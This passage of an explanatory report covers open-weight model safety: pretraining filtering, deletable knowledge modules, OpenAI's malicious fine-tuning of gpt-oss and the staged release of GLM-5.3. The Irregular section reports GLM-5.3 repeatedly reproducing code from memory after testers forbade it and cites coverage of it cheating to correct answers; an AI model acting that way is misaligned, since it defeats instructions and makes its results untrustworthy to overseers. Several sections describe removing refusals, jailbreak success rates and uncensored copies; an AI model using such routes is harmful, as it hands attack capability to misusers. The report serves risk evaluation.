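Token filtering also resisted fine-tuning better. Rathi and Radford compared it with unlearning, which tries to erase a subject after training. Restoring the token-filtered model's medical ability took 13 times as much text as restoring the unlearned model's. For a model trained on filtered documents, it took only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found over circuit breaking. The two experiments used different models, subjects and comparison methods, so the tamper resistance of document filtering may depend heavily on how the developer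 does it.

After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This is surprising because a model that knows no medicine might have trouble recognising medical questions and so be hard to train to refuse them. Rathi and Radford think the model had learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

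### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Another approach trains the model on dangerous text but limits which weights that text can change. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of a model's weights for biology. They updated only these weights when training on articles labelled as biology, then set them to zero after training.

This method handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. Here, the model already relies mostly on the reserved weights to predict biology text, so an unlabelled article mainly changes those weights too, and most of what the model learned from it is removed with them.

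Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. It gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering did, although it made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million after unlearning. A strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science withstood the same amount of fine-tuning.

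*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate group of artificial neurons, or module, for each subject. In one experiment, a model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Because the developer can keep or delete each module, a single training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and resisted fine-tuning about as well. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM removed the knowledge more thoroughly than filtering.

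For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the modules before publishing, because a module that is only switched off would still be in the checkpoint, and anyone who downloads it could switch it on. The developer could keep the full version on its own servers for vetted laboratories. AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named the method as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

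Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights. With the virology module removed, larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, but they were still better at virology than smaller ones. An attacker cares about the absolute level, so as models grow, a filter could become more effective by the researchers' measure while the published models became more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

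### Why hacking is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts because a model can learn them only from a small share of its training documents. Removing most papers on how dangerous viruses spread would rarely affect users of a general-purpose model, and laboratory results are hard to reconstruct from first principles.

Hacking depends much less on facts of this sort. Suppose a program copies a user's message into a space that is too small for it, and the end of the message overwrites something else in memory. A programmer has to understand this to fix it, and an intruder uses the same understanding to break in. The developer could delete every article about break-ins, but the model would still learn how memory, networks and passwords work from ordinary manuals and code. Removing that knowledge too would make the model bad at programming,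 and few people would download it.

Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills so closely tied to useful ones. Deleting GRAM's cybersecurity module made the model worse at predicting text about cybersecurity, but this doesn't settle the question, because nobody tested whether the model also became worse at finding flaws in a program. Anthropic concedes that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

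The case for accepting some loss is also stronger in biology than in software. In Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, Amodei worried that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defending against those viruses would take years. Software defenders, by contrast, can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it.

The facts that help a person make a pathogen also help others develop vaccines. A filter broad enough to stop a strong model from inferring what was removed might also remove much of what makes the model useful to scientists. The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* might not reveal this loss, because they cover school and college biology, not current research.

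### Rude words and bad intentions

Filtering seems to do little to prevent toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text before training. After refusal training, some of the filtered models were easier to jailbreak than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of the studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. A few examples in the prompt could also lead them to misbehave.

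A model needs no special knowledge to write an insult. If it has learned ordinary English, it already has the words, and it can learn how to combine them from a few examples. Willingness to comply with harmful requests also requires no special knowledge, since a model can learn it from any text in which people do as they are asked.

Training on toxic text may even help a model avoid producing it. To refuse an abusive request, the model has to recognise abuse. Rathi and Radford's model could recognise medicine by its unfamiliar vocabulary, but this wouldn't work for abuse, because the same words also appear in harmless conversation. A developer who wants a polite chatbot may therefore do better to leave some toxic text in the training data and train the model to respond well to it.

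## gpt-oss: testing a model without its safeguards before release

Filtering made little visible difference to what gpt-oss knew about biology, and no known training method reliably stops people from removing a model's refusals. OpenAI therefore could not rely on either safeguard when it prepared to release the model in August 2025. It measured how dangerous gpt-oss would be without them and used the result to help decide whether to release it.

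### What a refusal rate leaves out

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested safety by sending the finished model harmful requests and counting its refusals. Wallace and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's tests, point out that this covers only the published version, which a determined attacker will alter before using. A high refusal rate is useful to a company that runs the model as a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to what someone could do with a private copy.

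The harm people can do with a hosted model depends on what the model can do and how often its safeguards let a harmful request through. Anyone who downloads a model can train it to comply with nearly every request, so the decision to publish has to rest on what the model can do without safeguards. If it is too weak to help much with a weapon, the developer can publish it even though its refusals won't last, but better refusal training doesn't make it safe to publish a model that is strong enough to help.

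OpenAI estimated this ability through malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to make a model as harmful as possible. It kept the altered models private and described the training only in general terms.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. In July 2025, OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. It could protect that product with server-side safeguards, but it could not do the same for an open-weight model at that level.

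### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning skills, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers then acted as the attacker, using the system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, which is better than almost any real attacker would have.

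OpenAI first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology while searching the web, and another in cybersecurity while running programs inside a closed test environment. It skipped this training for the framework's remaining category, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from the High level in that category and OpenAI expected extra training to add little.

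### What the biology version could do

Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

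| Test | What it covers | Expert score used for comparison | Maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
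| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open models |

The first test shows how misleading a refusal rate can be. The published gpt-oss scores about 0% because it declines to answer, while the altered version beats the experts. The altered version's lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge is less certain, because Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished gpt-oss, and OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the final version, puts o3 ahead on that test too.

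OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this evaluation because a model with web access might look up the answers to questions about published procedures. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory and could not find online, then introduced mistakes and described what went wrong. Twelve experts took the test so that the model's score could be compared with theirs.

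SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. In SecureBio's wider evaluation, which included manual testing by experts, the altered model was below o3 in reliability and depth.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. Wallace and colleagues also asked the model each question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not raise its scores.

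### What the cybersecurity version could do

The cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 of these and tested it on a separate professional set. It did slightly better than before, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to the model card, it scored three percentage points below o3.

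A harder test used five simulated computer networks, in which the model had to chain several steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues expected that a human professional could complete all five.

Removing refusals made no difference here because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Web access barely helped either. The model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with security, such as misjudging time limits, guessing an answer too early or dropping an approach that was working.

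A patient attacker can try again, so the researchers also estimated how far repetition would help. They fitted this curve to the share of challenges solved within k attempts:

share solved = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, as in the earlier jailbreak calculation. If α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. On this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

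### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR's own account (2025) gives a good idea of how much the review could establish.

METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. OpenAI asked METR only to suggest improvements to the tests that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

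Within those limits, the review improved the evaluation. METR focused on ProtocolQA because o3 had already outscored the experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI then used. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' scores, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss further on finding mistakes in procedures, in case too little training explained its low score, but the score stayed below the experts'.

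METR judges that OpenAI carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations. The sixth was to state clearly what would make a model High. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later said that it has thresholds for biology and chemistry that it registered internally in advance. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can examine how OpenAI ran the tests but cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

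### The decision to publish

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning. The company also concluded that the model would not significantly advance what people could do in biology with open-weight models. It released both gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release them.

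The comparison with o3 suggests that the altered gpt-oss falls short of High, since o3 was generally stronger and also fell short. It does not show that gpt-oss is safer to release than o3, because a somewhat weaker model without server safeguards could still be more useful to an attacker.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI's conclusion about the state of open-weight biology rests on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow:

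marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it does not

Marginal risk is a sensible quantity to estimate for a single release decision. If an equally capable model is already free to download, keeping a second one private protects very few people and denies everyone else any benefits it would have had. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because the company would have so few ways to intervene once the model was out.

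However, benchmark scores measure only part of marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune, and how often they hallucinate. A model that matches other models' scores but needs less hardware could give more people the same ability.

The comparison was also uneven, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but lacked the capacity to do the same to rival models, so it underestimated what attackers could get from them. In the long-answer biology test, it used jailbreaks to get past the rival models' refusals, a much weaker attack than fine-tuning.

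A bigger problem arises when many developers reason this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability and that a score of 70 would make a model High. Each developer releases a model only if it scores no more than three points above the best one available. If each release scores three points above the last, the first scores 53, the second 56 and the seventh 71. The seventh model is High, and none of the developers would have released it at the start, when the best available model scored 50.

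OpenAI first used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison for gpt-oss, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, so OpenAI added them and found that they were competitive with the altered gpt-oss on biology. The new models made gpt-oss look like a smaller step than it would have a few weeks earlier, without changing what it could do.

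Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning the total harm people could do with the model. OpenAI applied both standards to gpt-oss. A fixed limit such as High stops the upward drift as long as every leading developer respects it. Once one of them publishes a High model anyway, the others can argue that theirs would add little risk, and if they accept that argument, the limit no longer restrains anyone.

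### When attackers improve after the release

The tests estimated the worst a strong attacker could do in the summer of 2025, but the weights will remain available for years. Attackers will be able to use them with better training methods, better data and better software that lets a model browse and run programs.

Web access accounted for much of the gain in biology, so a better search tool could raise the score further. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss often failed because it used its time poorly or stopped before finishing, and a program that tracks progress and divides up the work might prevent some of these failures. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small training sets. They note that an attacker could also train the model on the kinds of documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

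Attackers will need less money, too. If training costs fall 4.2-fold a year, as estimated in the Effective Altruism Forum essay discussed earlier, work that cost $1 million in August 2025 would cost about $57,000 two years later. People with less money than the attacker OpenAI imagined could then afford the same training.

OpenAI also left some well-resourced organisations out of its scenario. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and publishes the retrained model. The start-up might have no harmful purpose, but others could then fine-tune a model that already knows much more biology.

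Some evidence suggests that the 2025 estimate was close to the limit for its time. Wallace and colleagues tried several more ways to improve the cybersecurity version, and none added more than four percentage points. But they could try only methods that existed then. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little fine-tuning and extra reasoning raised models well above their advertised abilities, and they consider such hidden potential poorly understood in open-weight models.

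A developer could allow for this by publishing only when the tested worst case is well below its limit. Without OpenAI's thresholds, nobody outside the company can work out how much margin it left. If someone later finds a better way to bring out the model's abilities, repeating the tests would only show OpenAI how serious the problem has become.

### Measuring the gap with and without safeguards

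Malicious fine-tuning on OpenAI's scale is too expensive for most outside testers. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues published a simpler method, the Safety Gap Toolkit, which tests a model as released, removes its safeguards and tests it again. Unlike OpenAI's method, it does not train the model further in biology or hacking.

The toolkit combines two scores. Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of dangerous open-ended requests that it answers instead of refusing. Their product is an estimate of effective dangerous ability:

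effective dangerous ability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the increase in this number when the safeguards are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues measured it in five Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They wrote 1,111 dangerous requests for the test with a language model's help and did not publish answers to them.

Accuracy in biology rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing safeguards hardly affected it. But most of the released models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while those with safeguards removed answered up to 95%.

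The gap therefore grew with size in both families. If the smallest and largest Llama models each answered 5% of dangerous requests with safeguards and 95% without them, the gap would be about 0.5 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. With safeguards, their effective dangerous ability would be 0.03 and 0.04. A developer that tested only the released versions would see almost no difference between the models, although the larger one has far more knowledge.

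The formula probably understates how much size matters. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so the smallest Llama model's 55% may reflect little real knowledge. Larger models also lost less quality when fine-tuning removed their safeguards, with drops on harmless trivia questions ranging from 10 to 30 percentage points across models. Another method of removing safeguards had almost no effect on quality.

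TamperBench supports this, since its smallest models wrote less detailed harmful answers after tampering. But the toolkit covered only two model families, neither with tamper-resistant training, and multiplying the two scores is a rough shortcut. A model might answer a harmless question about a virus correctly and still give bad advice when someone asks for help growing it. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the toolkit would overestimate the danger in that case.

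The toolkit could help complete OpenAI's comparison by showing what rival open-weight models can do once their refusals are removed. It cannot replace malicious fine-tuning, because a model that scores poorly may improve a lot when someone with money and expertise trains it for a harmful task.

### Who else has published such tests

Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by early 2026. Casper and colleagues wrote in March that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues had found that even basic safety reporting was thin. Meta mentioned tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without giving methods or results, Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 had a brief section on refusals, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

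The most relevant later publication is Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which describes how the company assessed its open-weight model Inkling. The company considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. It supports releasing models in stages and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. It also commits to robust safety testing, a broader category than malicious fine-tuning. Government testers have examined GLM and Kimi models, but an outside test does not show what the developer knew when it decided to release the model.

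Such tests matter more as open-weight models improve. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best ones trail closed models by only 6 to 12 months. Researchers also think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Developers have little obligation to publish what they find. They measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, according to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to adopt a framework for reviewing models before release, but the framework is voluntary, and the order's benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities are classified. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests for tampering, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that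 improve their published scores but do little to stop an attacker.

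## GLM-5.3: first on a server, then free to download

OpenAI tested gpt-oss in private and then published both models on the same day. A year later the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3, a far stronger model, in two steps. It launched the model on its own servers on 14 August 2026, gave selected security partners early access, and published the weights about two weeks later. During those two weeks Z.ai could use the same kinds of safeguards that Anthropic uses for Claude. After that, anyone could privately run a model that was unusually good at attacking software.

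### A model trained to find flaws

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, but had more post-training, on longer and more varied tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments.

The practice worked. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on launch day that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. It is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was weaker at writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw in an attack. In a timed test, it completed 105 exploit-writing tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

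Similar practice had barely improved gpt-oss. Z.ai started from a stronger model and evidently trained it much more, so OpenAI's result may be a poor guide to what a large company can do with good weights. Such practice also gets around data filtering, because a model can learn to hack by solving exercises even if the developer removed articles on hacking from its training data. The developer can, however, leave out the exercises too.

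Z.ai said it would hold back the weights while it finished its security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no other Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying a release of weights.

### Which protections came with the file

Z.ai announced that it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users under a trusted access programme.

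| Protection | On Z.ai's servers | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | Z.ai decides which requests reach the model | Absent unless the holder adds a filter |
| Monitoring the model's work | Z.ai can notice an attack in progress and stop it | Absent unless the holder sets it up |
| Refusal training | Part of the weights | Comes with the file, but the holder can remove it |
| Verified users only | Z.ai checks the account | Absent: the holder has no account to check |

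Only refusal training remains after the model is downloaded, and TamperBench showed that it offers little protection against someone willing to fine-tune. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The trusted access programme is the oddest item in the table because, unless Z.ai removed the sensitive abilities from the published version, an unverified user could get them by downloading the model. Z.ai can still run the programme on its own service, and companies that prefer to rent the model may well sign up. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary and contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Z.ai published the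 weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them.

### What two weeks could achieve

A developer can change a model's weights until it publishes them. If a partner found an easy jailbreak in the first week, Z.ai could train the model to resist it before anyone had a permanent copy, or cancel the release.

The partners could use the time to search their own software for flaws and fix them. Z.ai opened a disclosure site on launch day and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers without a security budget.

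Two weeks is little time to confirm each flaw, write and test a repair, and get the people who run the software to install it. Anthropic gave defenders much longer with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's analysis of the Chinese model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

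A delay also gives outside testers a chance to report before the release becomes irreversible. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put its model Kimi K3 on a server on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American governments' testing institutes released joint results on 23 July. For GLM-5.3, the American institute published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. That was too late to affect the decision to release them, though the results could still help people prepare.

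### How good GLM-5.3 was at writing exploits

In September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Much of the comparison between models relies on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages.

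CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the test. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The 16 possible milestones range from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of available milestones the model reaches across all the flaws.

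| Model | Open weights | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 21.4% | US government |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32% | US and UK governments |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 38.1% | US government |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 40.7% | US government |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | 57.2% | US government |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Different testers use different settings, so a gap of a few points between rows means little. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 24% when the two governments reported on it again two weeks later. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is far too large for different settings to explain. Japan's AI Safety Institute found a similar jump, reporting on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026),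 a Japanese news report.

The scores also show how a rising baseline can mislead developers who consider only marginal risk. The best open-weight score rose from the low twenties to 54.4% in under eleven weeks, so a developer who looked only at the newest rival would have used a baseline more than twice as high in September as in June.

In Anthropic's results, GLM-5.3 was almost level with Claude Mythos Preview, building working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). With equal numbers of attempts, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5, but that is a later and stronger model than Mythos Preview, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

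The security firm Irregular tested the published checkpoint on 13 longer scenarios, based on real incidents, that required more than an exploit. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

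Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which helps less with unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so tests that use public code may inflate the scores of open and closed models alike. When the testers forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway, which should worry any company planning to let the model work unsupervised.

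### How easily people got past the refusals

CAISI's July tests of GLM-5.2 show how much the model's refusals depend on the wording of a request. The testers ran the downloaded weights on their own servers, which tested refusal training without any of Z.ai's server checks. They wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. The jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed.

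The testers then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working exploit without saying that the user means harm. It never refused, in sessions of up to 300 turns. Its refusal training had apparently taught it to recognise malicious language, which an attacker can leave out. Refusing every such task would make the model much less useful to security professionals, who write exploits to prove that a flaw matters. A provider running the model on a server can consider the request alongside what it knows about the customer, but a downloaded model can only use the prompt.

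CAISI describes these figures as a lower bound on misuse, because its testers used only prompts and did not modify the weights. It also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The model did better on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. This resistance protects honest operators, who have no reason to train it away.

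Z.ai had said it would strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards before publication, but later tests showed little sign of stronger safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used what they call simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells access to closed models. GLM-5.2 had already attracted developers abroad who found it close to the leading American models at a much lower price, and customers and governments that become wary of open weights are likely to buy more from Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who has the same interest, also warned about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills three days after GLM-5.3's launch. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's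 GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since people who run such models need chips.

Government testers and Z.ai's own scores support Anthropic's claim about ability, so it doesn't depend much on trusting Anthropic. The range of 64% to 100% has less outside support. Irregular's tests and CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 both suggest weak refusals, but neither measured what Anthropic measured. The comparison with Claude also reflects where the models run, since Anthropic's server classifiers back up Claude's refusals.

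### How far open models trail closed ones

The time between a closed model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open one is useful to defenders, who can prepare while the provider still controls access. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this lag for cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

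The testers used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

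The gap was wider on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because AISI has fewer networks to test on than short tasks, and because a model may stall because it plans poorly, not because it lacks hacking skill.

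AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It made little effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Price also matters to anyone planning many attempts. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

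AISI warned that these figures could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on Anthropic's exploit test, and its weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This is only one test of one skill, but the result fits AISI's range.

A month earlier, Kimi K3 had looked further behind the best closed models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in ExploitBench and found that it never reached the most serious stage of an attack, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' server safeguards to see what the models could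 do, so the public versions would have been less helpful to an attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. If runs were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten more attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a well-defended network, the first few failures might well end the attempt.

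### Altered copies and the sites that host them

The first commercial version of GLM-5.3 without refusals appeared within days of the weights' release. On 31 August an American start-up announced that it had removed the model's refusals while keeping its reasoning and programming ability, according to 商傳媒 (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet. The start-up markets its version for offensive security work and for testing other AI systems, apparently to developers frustrated by the caution of models such as Fable 5. The start-up, rather than Z.ai, now decides what this version refuses, and it says the model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

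Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation. The US government's voluntary framework for checking models before release does not cover open-weight ones.

A paid service of this kind at least has an operator who can choose to add server safeguards. CAISI needed several of Nvidia's data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. Few individuals own these chips, so many people who want such a model will rent access to one. A group that can afford its own chips can run the model without those safeguards.

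In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 free models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Because the count relies on labels, it probably includes many small models that would be no help in a serious attack and misses altered models with innocuous names.

Hugging Face removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November. Stokel-Walker questions whether the site follows its own content policy on uncensored models. The question has become more sensitive since Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, because Nvidia's chief executive is one of the best-known advocates of open models.

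A site that removes models because of how they are advertised has a clear rule, but the maker can upload the same file again with a blander description. A rule based on what the model does would catch more, but the site would have to test thousands of uploads. That rule would also affect researchers who study models that don't refuse requests and security teams that use them to test their own systems. Even where removal deters casual users, anyone with the original GLM-5.3 file and modest skill can make a new altered copy.

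### What defenders gain

Z.ai made a serious argument that advanced defensive tools should not be reserved for the few organisations that closed providers select. Most of the software that companies depend on includes code from small open-source projects, and very few of the maintainers of these projects would qualify for Project Glasswing. With an open-weight model, they can check their own code without applying for access. A bank can do the same without sending its code to an outside company, and no provider can change or withdraw the model halfway through the work.

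Open models may also help when closed ones refuse, as Hugging Face found when it turned to GLM-5.2 during a breach. Fasano and colleagues criticise Z.ai's safeguards in their report, but accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest case for open models is that they keep power over the technology from concentrating in a few hands.

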